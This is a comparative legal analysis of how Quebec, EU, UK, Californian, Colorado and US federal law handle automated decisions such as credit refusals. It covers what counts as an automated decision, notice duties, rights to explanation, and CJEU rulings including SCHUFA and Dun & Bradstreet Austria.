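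In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit score could be a "decision" under Article 22. The article applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the doubt was whether a number could be a decision at all, since nobody disputed that software produced the score or that Article 22 could cover a refusal of credit.

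The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the word "decision" in Article 22 GDPR a broad meaning that can include the calculation of a probability. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behaved. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes a passage saying that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Most of the practical effect on OQ, the loan applicant, came from the score.

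The Court was also worried that companies could circumvent Article 22 if a score were treated as only a preparatory step, according to reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it had made no decision. The bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could not have obtained an explanation from the bank either, despite having a right to one.

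The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a loan officer to the process. The Court treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision, so it did not have to work out how much the bank's staff contributed later. If the bank follows the score almost every time, the calculation still counts as the decision even when an officer signs the refusal.

But the judgment applies only where the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, and the Court set no percentage threshold for that. As Michalsons explains, the German court in Wiesbaden still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

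The ruling may apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit bureaus to AI systems that produce the basis for someone else's decision, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. The same argument could apply to an employer that almost always follows software's ranking of job candidates.

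### The French benefits case

A French case raises the question of whether SCHUFA also applies when a public agency uses a score to choose whom to investigate. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which runs the country's family benefits system, uses an algorithm to look for overpayments. According to the legal challenge, published in English by Amnesty International (2024), the algorithm gives each beneficiary a monthly score between 0 and 1 for the probability that they were overpaid. It also uses data on relatives, such as spouses and children. The benefits reach 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children.

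The details of someone's declarations can make a large difference. Households can correct income figures that the system has filled in for them. According to ethics committee minutes published by CAF, a household that lowers the figure by €150 on each of at least two quarterly declarations is 2.9 times as likely to belong to the group the algorithm is looking for.

Fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the agency's refusal to withdraw the algorithm. They argue that the algorithm discriminates and violates Article 22. On Article 22, the parties disagree mainly about which step counts as the decision.

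La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing by the digital rights group leading the challenge, sets out both sides' positions on whether the score is a decision. The agency says it is not, because inspectors do not see the scores and only a formal administrative act can count as a decision. The applicants reply that inspectors receive lists of files ranked by score, and cite the ethics committee's observation that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 per cent. They also say that "decision" has its own meaning in EU law, independent of French administrative law.

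The applicants' argument seems strongest for that top 1 per cent, since a score that almost always leads to an investigation resembles one that almost always leads to a refused loan. It is weaker for the people below them, whose scores only change their chances of being investigated. An investigation is also less final than a loan refusal, because an inspector may find nothing wrong. But investigations are not rare. By the applicants' figures, high scores led to 254,158 checks in 2021, or about 1.9 per cent of households receiving benefits.

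On 15 January 2026 the agency published the source code of its current algorithm. Five days later, La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) announced that ten more organisations had joined the case, bringing the total to 25, and called for the French court to refer it to the Court of Justice. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reported that the written stage was due to end that month and that the organisations expected a public hearing in the spring. The Netherlands has had a similar debate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) is the Dutch regulator's advice to the government on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking.

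If a Quebec public body used software alone to select a person's file this way, section 65.2 might require it to tell her so, even if a human inspector later decided whether she owed any money. Choosing her file over another person's looks like a decision about her, and an investigation has effects on her.

### How much a human has to do

The GDPR uses "solely" where Quebec's law uses "exclusively". Neither word makes clear whether a decision is covered when a person takes part but contributes almost nothing. If any human involvement were enough to exempt a decision, a lender could avoid the rules by having an employee approve every automated result without reviewing it.

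The European authorities rejected that reading in their 2018 guidelines, under which human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch regulator has tried to turn this into practical advice. Its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on its staff's experience and on court decisions, which the regulator called scarce. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, summarised the draft as requiring real authority to overrule the software, so a rubber stamp would not qualify. The final guidance came out on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* adds that the human assessor must consider all the relevant factors,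 including those the algorithm did not use.

That last requirement usefully distinguishes reviewing a person's file from reviewing a computer's answer. A loan officer who sees only "14 per cent, refuse" can hardly disagree unless she has other information to weigh against the estimate, such as the fact that the applicant left her last job for a better one.

The United Kingdom has written a similar idea into statute. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling led to the decision.

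Quebec's statutes contain nothing comparable, but under the government's guide, a decision is exclusively automated when no human intervention had "répercussions réelles" (real consequences) for it. Caron likewise advises businesses that a technical step or an automatic validation is not enough human involvement if the person has no real power to decide. These readings are sensible, but a lender could still argue in court that "exclusively" has its ordinary meaning, and that a process involving an employee is therefore not exclusively automated.

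### The American definitions

California's regulations define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

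This test is close to the European one, although "substantially" sounds looser. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by providing a key factor in it, but the regulator dropped that language in 2025. California's final rules also exclude advertising from the significant decisions they cover, whereas it is unclear whether Quebec's rules apply to adverts.

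Colorado's test is broader because a system only has to materially influence a human decision. The comparable test in the repealed 2024 act was whether an AI system was a "substantial factor" in the decision. Courts have not yet interpreted the new wording, but a score that a loan officer nearly always follows would probably count as a material influence.

The older American credit laws apply however much or little a human contributed, so they avoid the problem of determining whether a decision was "exclusively" automated. FCRA applies when a lender bases a refusal "in whole or in part" on a consumer report, even if the report contributed only a little.

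### Four versions of the loan refusal

These differences are easier to see if the Montréal lender's procedure changes while the applicant's figures stay the same. In the original example, the software rejects her application and no employee looks at her file.

In another version, an employee must approve each refusal before the email goes out, and she approves them all. On the government's reading of "exclusively", section 12.1 still applies because her approval has no real consequences. The GDPR, British and Californian tests should also cover these refusals unless the lender can show that she really assesses each file. She could be considering every case carefully and always agreeing with the model, but that is unlikely.

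Now suppose that the employee overrides 50 of the model's 1,000 refusals each month, or 5 per cent. This shows that she can change the result, but not how she treated the other 950. She may have read every file and found the model right most of the time, or she may have opened only the 50 files where a customer had telephoned to complain. In the first case, the refusals are probably not exclusively automated. In the second, 950 people received an exclusively automated decision.

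Finally, suppose the lender drops its own model and relies on the credit bureau's score. A loan officer formally decides, but she refuses almost everyone who scores below 660, and the applicant has a 640. Under SCHUFA, the bureau itself would make a fully automated decision by calculating the applicant's score, and the applicant could demand an explanation from the bureau.

Quebec has no clear equivalent. Under the English text of section 12.1, the bureau could say that it only sells scores and decides nothing. The French text helps the applicant more because it leaves open who renders the decision. Even then, the eventual decision has to be exclusively automated, so the applicant would still need to show that the loan officer's part in it was only nominal.

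The table assumes that the employee who overrides 5 per cent reads every file. For California, it also assumes that the exemption for financial data does not apply.

| Law | No human | Employee approves everything | Employee overrides 5% | Bureau score almost always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Unclear; depends on the loan officer's real role |
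| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes, if approval is a token gesture | Probably not | Yes, for the bureau's score |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Unclear; SCHUFA does not bind British courts |
| California ADMT rules | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Depends on the loan officer's analysis |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Very probably | Probably | Probably |
| ECOA duty to give reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

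In the 5 per cent column, the applicant could also try to use SCHUFA under the GDPR, by arguing that the lender's own model made the decision because the employee followed it 95 per cent of the time. The lender could answer that the gap in protection that worried the Court does not exist when one company both calculates the score and decides on the loan. The French case may help show whether that answer works, since the score and the checks there belong to the same benefits system.

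### The nominal human and Quebec's narrow wording

In principle, then, a lender in Quebec should not escape section 12.1 by adding an employee who approves everything, but it might in practice, because the lender itself decides whether its process is exclusively automated. If it decides that the process is not, the applicant receives no notice and has little reason to suspect that a machine made the decision, or to ask the CAI to look into it.

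Human review that is slightly more than a rubber stamp would also be cheap. An employee who handles 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she costs the lender $30 an hour, each review costs 60 cents. She might notice a typing error in someone's income, but she would rarely have time to question the model's estimate. If the lender gave her access to each file and the authority to overrule the software, an investigator would have to check how long she spent on files and how often she changed anything to determine whether her role was real.

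The main argument for the narrow wording is that fully automated decisions deserve special treatment. A loan officer who considers an application can be asked about it later and might notice something unusual. A broader rule would also cover many ordinary decisions. Loan officers have used credit scores for decades, and few people would call all their decisions automated. Under a Colorado-style test, businesses might send so many notices that customers stop reading them. And if adding a competent reviewer removes some legal duties, more businesses may employ one.

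The argument against excluding decisions that an employee reviews is that applicants need reasons just as much when an employee has agreed with the model. People tend to trust a computer's answer, especially when they see hundreds a day, so even a conscientious employee may add little. If employees override the model in 5 per cent of cases, the model probably determined most of the results, yet section 12.1 would give the applicant no explanation of how the model assessed her.

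De Cooman and Dejaer identify a similar difficulty in EU law, where human oversight is meant to protect people but could leave them with less information. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as credit scoring. If a person effectively controls each decision beforehand, the decision may no longer be solely automated, and the applicant would then lose the GDPR's right to information about the system's logic. She would have Article 86 of the AI Act instead, but it does not cover the logic.

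A narrow trigger is easier to justify for notice than for explanation. A notice that no human took part makes sense only when that is true, but an explanation is just as useful when a human did take part, and ECOA already requires reasons in both cases. Quebec could keep "exclusively" for the notice and still require an explanation whenever software materially influenced the decision.

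## What people must be told without asking

In practice, the Montréal applicant's rights to an explanation and to human review depend on notice. Section 12.1 entitles her to an explanation even if the lender never tells her that software refused her, but she would have to guess that she has this right. An email that begins "we have reviewed your application" doesn't show whether a loan officer or a program did the reviewing, and few people would write back to ask. If she finds out much later, the information used in the decision may be gone, since the lender has to keep it for only one year afterward.

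### One application, four timetables

Suppose she opens the lender's online form at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, when California's rules are in force, and submits it at 10:05. The software rejects her application at 10:06, and the lender's email arrives at 10:10. The table shows what the lender would have to tell her in each place, assuming that California's exemption for financial data does not apply.

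| Moment | Quebec | European Union | California | American credit law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, she opens the form | Why the lender wants her information, and her rights over it | That software will decide, the logic involved and the likely consequences | Notice before use, including any right to opt out | Nothing about how the lender will decide |
| 10:10, the refusal arrives | Last chance to say that the decision was fully automated | That the credit assessment was automated, and how to contest it | Nothing more unless she asks | The lender may give its reasons now |
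| End of March | Nothing more unless she asks | Same information as at 10:00, for data from the credit bureau, due within a month | Nothing more unless she asks | Notice of the refusal due within 30 days of a completed application |

Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) of the GDPR require early notice. The lender must disclose that automated decision-making exists, explain its logic, and describe its significance and likely consequences for the person. The European authorities' 2018 guidelines give the example of a credit application, for which the lender should describe the main characteristics it considers, where the information comes from and why it is relevant. The lender does not have to publish the algorithm.

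Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* describes the GDPR's wording as similar to that of section 12.1. The triggers are similar, but the notices are quite different. A European applicant learns something about how the system works before she hands over her data, while an applicant in Quebec may learn only after handing over her data that there was a system.

The GDPR does not specifically require a second notice when the lender refuses her, but the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) does for consumer loans. Its rules apply through national law from 20 November 2026. Lenders must promptly tell rejected applicants if the assessment was automated, and must also tell them about their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

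In California, a business must display its notice prominently, no later than when it collects the information it plans to process with automated decision-making technology. The notice must state the specific purpose, not a vague one such as "improving our services", along with the categories of information that affect the output and how the business uses that output to decide. It must also explain how to opt out, or which exception to the opt-out the business relies on.

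American lenders do not have to mention automation. When they refuse credit, Regulation B requires them either to give the applicant specific reasons or to tell her that she can get them by asking within 60 days. The refusal notice also identifies the federal agency that supervises the lender. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, FCRA requires the lender to tell her that she has a right to a free copy of the report.

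An early notice lets people choose another lender. But it goes to every applicant, including those who will be approved, and they may overlook it among the loan terms and privacy policy. A notice in the refusal email reaches someone with a reason to read it, though by then the lender already has her data. European consumer lenders now have to give both notices.

Some of the other laws also separate notice at collection from notice about a decision. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's notice at collection and also requires organisations to inform people about significant automated decisions made about them. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of most high-risk AI systems to tell people that they are subject to such a system, even if an employee makes the final decision. EU institutions have agreed to postpone the chapter that contains this duty.

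### What the Quebec notice must contain

Quebec's deadline for giving notice became later as the reform progressed. The Commission d'accès à l'information had proposed notice at collection. Bill 64, as introduced, would have required public bodies to give notice "at the time of or before the decision". *Amendments adopted PL 64*, a set of amendments to the bill, replaced that wording in section 65.2 with the same later deadline as in section 12.1.

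The difference is four minutes for a loan refusal, but it is larger for decisions that organisations never announce. Suppose the lender's software offers the applicant a higher interest rate than it offers other customers, and she sees only the rate. Under the bill's original wording, the lender would have had to notify her by the time the software chose the rate. Under the enacted wording, the lender could argue that it never informed her of a decision, so the deadline never arrived. The better reading is that the lender must still notify her and the deadline is only an outer limit, but even then there is no date after which the lender is clearly late.

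The lender has to tell the applicant only that the decision was fully automated. It may leave out its reasons and the information it used until she asks, and it does not have to describe the model or name its supplier.

For public bodies, the guide from the Gouvernement du Québec adds an item to the mandatory notice. The body must tell the person that she can submit observations to an employee who is able to review the decision, and give the necessary details, such as how to contact that employee. Section 65.2 does not expressly require this. The requirement presumably derives from the duty to give the person an opportunity to comment.

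The same inference works for businesses, because section 12.1 imposes the same duty in nearly the same words. A person can hardly use an opportunity that she does not know about. Torys (2022) also read the section as requiring businesses to give people a way to reach a representative who can review the decision. A business could object that section 12.1 lists what people must be told, some of it at once and some on request, without mentioning the reviewer's details, and that section 3.1 already makes it publish contact information for the person in charge of protecting personal information. But that person may have no authority over loans. A lender that leaves out the reviewer's details takes a legal risk that it could avoid by adding one line of text.

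Neither the act nor the guide requires the notice to mention the right to an explanation. An applicant could therefore receive a compliant notice that software rejected her application and still not know that she can ask why.

Section 12.1 also does not specify the form of the notice, but the information that a business must give at collection under section 8 has to be in "clear and simple language". IAB Canada suggested a layered notice, with general information in a privacy policy or FAQ and more specific information on forms or in pop-ups. It advised making the notice more direct and prominent for more important decisions. As good practice, it also recommended telling loan applicants in advance that software could approve or refuse them, what kinds of data it may analyse, and how to ask questions or comment. A lender that followed this advice would come fairly close to giving the notice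 that European law requires at collection.

A privacy policy alone seems a poor way to comply. If a lender's policy says that the lender "may" use automated processing, and loan officers handle some applications, an applicant cannot tell how hers was decided. The words "not later than" allow early notice, but the notice must tell her that this decision was fully automated.

In its 2026 report, the Commission d'accès à l'information recommends that organisations give people relevant information earlier, "juste à temps" (just in time), when they are making a choice about their data. Deciding whether to apply for a loan is such a choice, so the change could bring Quebec closer to California. The Commission also recommends simple summaries of privacy policies, perhaps as graphics, and extending existing information duties to inferences. The lender might then have to tell the applicant that it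 will estimate her chance of default. The report reached the National Assembly on 11 June 2026, and a parliamentary committee is due to study it and hear from interested groups, according to the Commission's *Publication du rapport quinquennal 2026* (2026).

### Section 8.1 and tracking technology

Section 8.1 separately requires businesses to disclose technology that can profile, identify or locate people. If a lender's website records which pages a customer visits to guess whether she would like a credit card, and its app reads her phone's location, the lender must tell her about both, even if it never makes a decision about her. The lender must also explain how to activate these functions, which suggests that they are supposed to be off until she turns them on.

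That assumption makes it hard to apply section 8.1 to the credit model, even though the model profiles her. On a broad reading, the online form and the model are one technology, and the lender must disclose the profiling before she fills anything in. On a narrower reading, the form only collects her answers, and the profiling happens later in another system. The narrower reading fits the text a little better, because an applicant cannot sensibly leave the credit assessment switched off and still apply for credit. It also means section 8.1 does not reliably make up for the late notice under section 12.1.

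### A notice for the loan case

The lender could meet its Quebec duty with an email like this one:

> We have declined your application for a $10,000 loan. Our software made this decision using your personal information, and no employee took part. If there is anything you would like us to consider, you can call Julie Gagnon, credit review officer, at 514-555-0142. She can change the decision. You can also ask us why we declined your application and what information we used, and have any mistakes in that information corrected.

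Section 12.1 expressly requires the second sentence. The officer's name and number follow the guide's approach. The last sentence is voluntary at this stage, but it is easy to add and describes rights the applicant might otherwise miss. The lender would also need a French version, since Quebec's Charter of the French Language gives consumers the right to be informed and served in French.

A European lender would have to put something like this on the application form, along with its legal basis, how long it keeps the data and other standard privacy information:

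> Our software decides automatically whether to approve this loan. It estimates how likely you are to default, based on your income, your debts, your time in your current job and a score from a credit bureau. If the estimate is too high, we will decline your application.

In California, the form would need a similar description and a further passage:

> You can opt out of this automated decision using the link below. If you do, a loan officer will assess your application instead. You can also ask us how the software used your information to reach its decision. We will not treat you worse for using these rights.

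A Californian business can withhold the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. It would then tell people about the appeal instead of the opt-out. The Quebec email already offers something close to that appeal, so the main thing missing is a description of the system before the applicant commits herself.

### Public registers of algorithms

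A notice to one person cannot show how many automated systems an organisation runs, and it reaches only people the organisation has already made a decision about. A public register can help journalists, researchers and people who have not yet applied for anything.

In February 2024 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a provincial advisory body, recommended a public register of the AI systems used in government. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique presented mandatory declarations as the answer to that recommendation in *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique* (2024). Under *Arrêté numéro 2024-01 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024), published in the Gazette officielle du Québec, public bodies must declare their AI systems and projects to the government's chief information officer by 15 June each year. They must describe what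 each system does, why they use it, whom it serves and what kind of data it involves, as well as any estimated costs and benefits.

These declarations go to the government, and the public sees less. The Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs' *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration* lists each project's name, category, public body, ministerial portfolio, expected benefits and status. It leaves out cybersecurity projects and replaces the names of products and suppliers with generic ones. It has categories for "decision support" and "automation", but none for systems that make decisions about people on their own. Someone who was refused a provincial bursary could not use it to find out whether section 65.2 applied to her. The SFPQ, a public-service union, complained in its *Considérations sur l'arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*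 that information about government AI systems was not easily accessible to the public.

The list is growing quickly. Djidonou's *AI in Quebec's Public Administration* counted 168 projects at 65 public bodies in 2024 and 258 projects at 82 bodies in 2025. In each year, about half the projects were already in use. But 58 of the 82 bodies were new to the list, which implies that 41 of the original 65 had disappeared from it or were listed under another name. These changes make it hard to track an organisation's systems over time.

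In its 2026 report, the Commission d'accès à l'information calls the government's first steps promising. It recommends that a law or regulation specify what public bodies must publish about each AI system they plan or deploy, and guarantee a central register of algorithms. These rules could go in Quebec's existing regulation on the proactive publication of documents. But that regulation covers only 7 per cent of the bodies subject to the Access Act, so the Commission also wants to extend it to all of them.

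In its *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique also asks public bodies to inform citizens and businesses clearly when they use AI, for instance by displaying a visual marker on a digital service. This request extends to AI that only assists an employee, which section 65.2 does not cover. But people cannot learn from such a marker whether the system made a decision about them or whom to contact about it.

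None of these registers would include the Montréal lender, because they cover only public bodies. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of most high-risk systems to register them in a public database, whether their customers are public or private. Since the lender's own engineers built its credit model, the lender would count as the provider and have to register the model before using it in the EU.

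## What must be explained when a person asks

When the Montréal applicant replies to the refusal email to ask why, section 12.1 requires the lender to tell her what personal information it used, why it refused her, and that she can have the information corrected. No court or regulator has settled how detailed that answer must be. European judges have interpreted a similar duty in the GDPR, and American lenders have been writing reasons for refusals since the 1970s, so their experience offers some guidance.

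### The personal information used

The lender should give the applicant the four figures themselves, not just their names, because she can hardly ask it to correct a number she has not seen.

The lender should probably give the applicant the 14 per cent estimate too. The software compared it with the lender's limit, so the lender clearly used it. The remaining question is whether the estimate is personal information, and section 27 of the act, on access, suggests that it is. According to the text on LégisQuébec, a person can obtain computerised personal information in a portable format unless it was "created or inferred using personal information concerning him". That exception would be unnecessary if inferences were not personal information. It also limits only the format, so the applicant could still ask for an ordinary written copy of the estimate.

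Section 12.1 refers to the personal information used to render the decision, but the law firm BLG noted that it doesn't say the information must be about the person who asks. This matters when a lender builds its model from the records of past borrowers. BLG thought no reading of the law would entitle a loan applicant to those borrowers' files, but that a business might have to describe what kinds of information they contained. The lender could reply that it used those records to build the model and only the applicant's own information to decide her case. That seems the more natural reading, though it would keep her from learning that the model was based on borrowers quite unlike her.

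### Reasons, factors and parameters

In BLG's view, a duty to give "the reasons" is equivalent to a duty to explain the decision. BLG also doubted that machine learning allows a useful explanation in many cases, since the answer may be too superficial to be meaningful or too technical to follow. In the loan case, "Your risk was too high" would be too superficial, because it is true of everyone the lender refuses. A printout of the model's calculation would be specific to the applicant but too technical for her to understand. Neither would meet the standard in the Gouvernement du Québec's guide, under which the answer should let a person understand the decision and its grounds.

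One workable approach is to treat the reasons as why the estimate led to a refusal, and the factors as what pushed the estimate up. Here the reason is that the estimate, 14 per cent, exceeds the lender's limit of 10 per cent. The limit is the best candidate for a "parameter", since it is a setting the lender chose and the applicant can understand. The numbers inside a large model are poor candidates because there may be millions of them, with no small group that counts as the principal ones.

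The lender may leave out minor factors, because the factors it must disclose under section 12.1 are the "principal" ones, but the section doesn't specify how many to name. A lender that named all four inputs would not have identified the principal ones. It is also unclear whether the lender must rank the factors or say whether each one helped or hurt the application. "Employment history" names a factor, but the applicant would learn much more from "your four months in your current job counted against you". If the purpose is to let her understand the decision, the lender should at least say whether each factor helped or hurt.

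The factors must also be those that led to the decision. If the main reason for the refusal was her short time in the job, the lender cannot tell her that it was her credit score. The lender has to calculate which factors mattered most, and different methods can give different answers. Suppose the lender calculates that her time in the job mattered most, followed by her debts, and that the other two figures made little difference.

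### What correction can achieve

If the applicant asks in writing for a correction, the lender has 30 days to answer. If it agrees, it must send her a free copy of the corrected information. If it refuses, it must give its reasons, cite the provision it relies on and, if she asks, help her understand the refusal.

But the act does not require the lender to run the model again. Suppose the credit bureau wrongly recorded a missed payment, and her score rises from 640 to 700 once it fixes the mistake. The lender would have to correct the score in its file, but the refusal would stand until she persuaded someone to review it or applied again.

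Correcting the estimate itself would be harder. In its 2020 consultation paper, *Intelligence artificielle*, the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, suggested two options. Either people would not have to prove an inference inaccurate, or they would get a separate right to modify an inference, opinion or judgement that an automated system had made about them. The act contains no such separate right. In a dispute, the lender would have to justify keeping the estimate, but it might only need to show that the model had calculated it properly from the right figures.

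Section 12.1 also sets no deadline for the explanation and requires no particular form for the request. BLG concluded that a person can ask by telephone as well as in writing. A request for access under section 27, however, must be in writing and go to the person in charge of protecting personal information. If the lender doesn't answer within 30 days, that counts as a refusal. The applicant would therefore do well to ask in one letter for both the explanation and a copy of her file.

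### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" but does not list reasons or factors. Scholars were arguing about that phrase a year before the regulation began to apply.

In a 2017 article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation requires organisations to explain how a system works in general, but not to explain a particular decision after it is made. Only recital 71, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. An earlier draft had included such a right in the binding text, so its absence from the final version looked deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 require the information when an organisation collects data, before there is a decision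 to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it should require the same information. On this view, the applicant could learn that the lender's model considers income, debts, employment and credit history, but not which of them had led to her refusal.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They thought the Oxford authors had paid too little attention to the word "meaningful". Information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and it should help her use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that the line between system and decision was so sharp. A model like the lender's always gives the same output for the same inputs, so someone who really understood its logic could work out why it had refused her.

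Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had the stronger argument about the drafting history, but Selbst and Powles had the stronger one about purpose, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the grounds for it. Some of the disagreement was about terminology, since both sides accepted that Articles 13 to 15 required some information about the logic. But it also affected whether the applicant would get a general description of the model or an answer about her own case.

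### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, concerns a dispute over a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. A phone operator refused to give the customer, CK, the contract or to extend it because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at its prediction.

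That judgment became final, but CK still received nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She challenged the city before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data the company had processed about her, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
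- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which it treated different data as equivalent.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the company had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

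### What the Court required

In its ruling of 27 February 2025, the Court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch text uses a word for useful, the Romanian text uses one for relevant, and the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be useful, relevant and easy to understand.

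The Court then reasoned from the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had. People need the information mainly to express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also relied on recital 71, which Wachter and her colleagues had discounted. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

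The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. It cannot satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty is the same however complicated the company's system is.

For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the Montréal applicant, for example, that it would have approved the loan if she had been in her job for 18 months. This might satisfy a European court but not section 12.1, because it leaves out her debts, the second most important factor.

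The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It accepted that CK could use the general right of access to check her own data, and it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her. But someone who receives a short, clear explanation usually cannot tell whether it is true. CK would have found the formula and the comparison scores hard to use, but another expert could have used them to test the company's account.

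Under the GDPR, trade secrets do not excuse a company from explaining. If the company believes the information it owes includes a trade secret or another person's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The person cannot be refused all information. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a national law cannot fix the outcome of every case in advance.

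This stops a company from judging its own claim to secrecy, but it helps only people prepared to complain and wait. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the Court's ruling, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

### When a request is abusive

A year later, the Court considered a request for access to data that seemed to be more about compensation than information. A man living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing online reports that he regularly subscribed to companies' newsletters, asked for access and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026).

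The GDPR lets organisations refuse "excessive" requests. On 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* that even a person's first request can be excessive. The company must show that the person made the request with an abusive intention, such as creating artificial grounds for compensation, rather than to find out about the processing and check that it was lawful. Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so and how soon they asked for access. Public reports that they have made many similar requests and claims can also count against them. The German court hearing the case still had to apply this test.

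The ruling poses little risk to a rejected loan applicant. She provided her data to get a loan and is asking about it because the lender refused her. Even if she is considering a discrimination claim, she has not invented the grounds for it. The Court had also already held in 2023 that a patient could request his medical records to prepare a claim against his dentist. Some companies may still try to dismiss awkward requests as abusive, but they would have to prove the abuse.

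Under section 46 of Quebec's private-sector act, by contrast, a business that wants to disregard a request must ask the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) for permission, normally within the 30 days it has to reply. The CAI can agree if requests are obviously improper because of their number or repetitive nature, or if they are inconsistent with the purpose of the act. In its 2026 report, the CAI asked for a stronger power to stop someone who repeatedly abuses the right of access from making further requests to a given organisation without permission. It also recommended that an organisation that misses the deadline for asking to disregard a request should lose the right to do so.

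### Trade secrets in Quebec

Quebec's private-sector act has no trade secret exception. Sections 37 to 41 list the grounds on which a business may or must withhold personal information, such as serious harm to the person's health or to a third party, or interference with an investigation. A lender that refused to give an applicant her credit score or the model's estimate would have to cite a provision of law, and there seems to be none about trade secrets.

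But those sections are about access to personal information, and a model's design is not personal information. BLG advised businesses to be careful about giving reasons that could reveal their own or a supplier's trade secrets, or help fraudsters exploit the system. The lender could reasonably withhold its formula, since section 12.1 requires only the principal factors and parameters. The 10 per cent limit is a more difficult case, because a competitor might like to know it, but the applicant cannot tell how close she came without it. If the limit is one of the principal parameters, the lender has no clear legal ground for leaving it out.

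Another exception, in section 39, could matter more to her. It lets a business withhold personal information if disclosing it would be likely to affect judicial proceedings in which either side has an interest. An applicant who has already sued the lender for discrimination might therefore find it harder to obtain her file than one who asks before suing.

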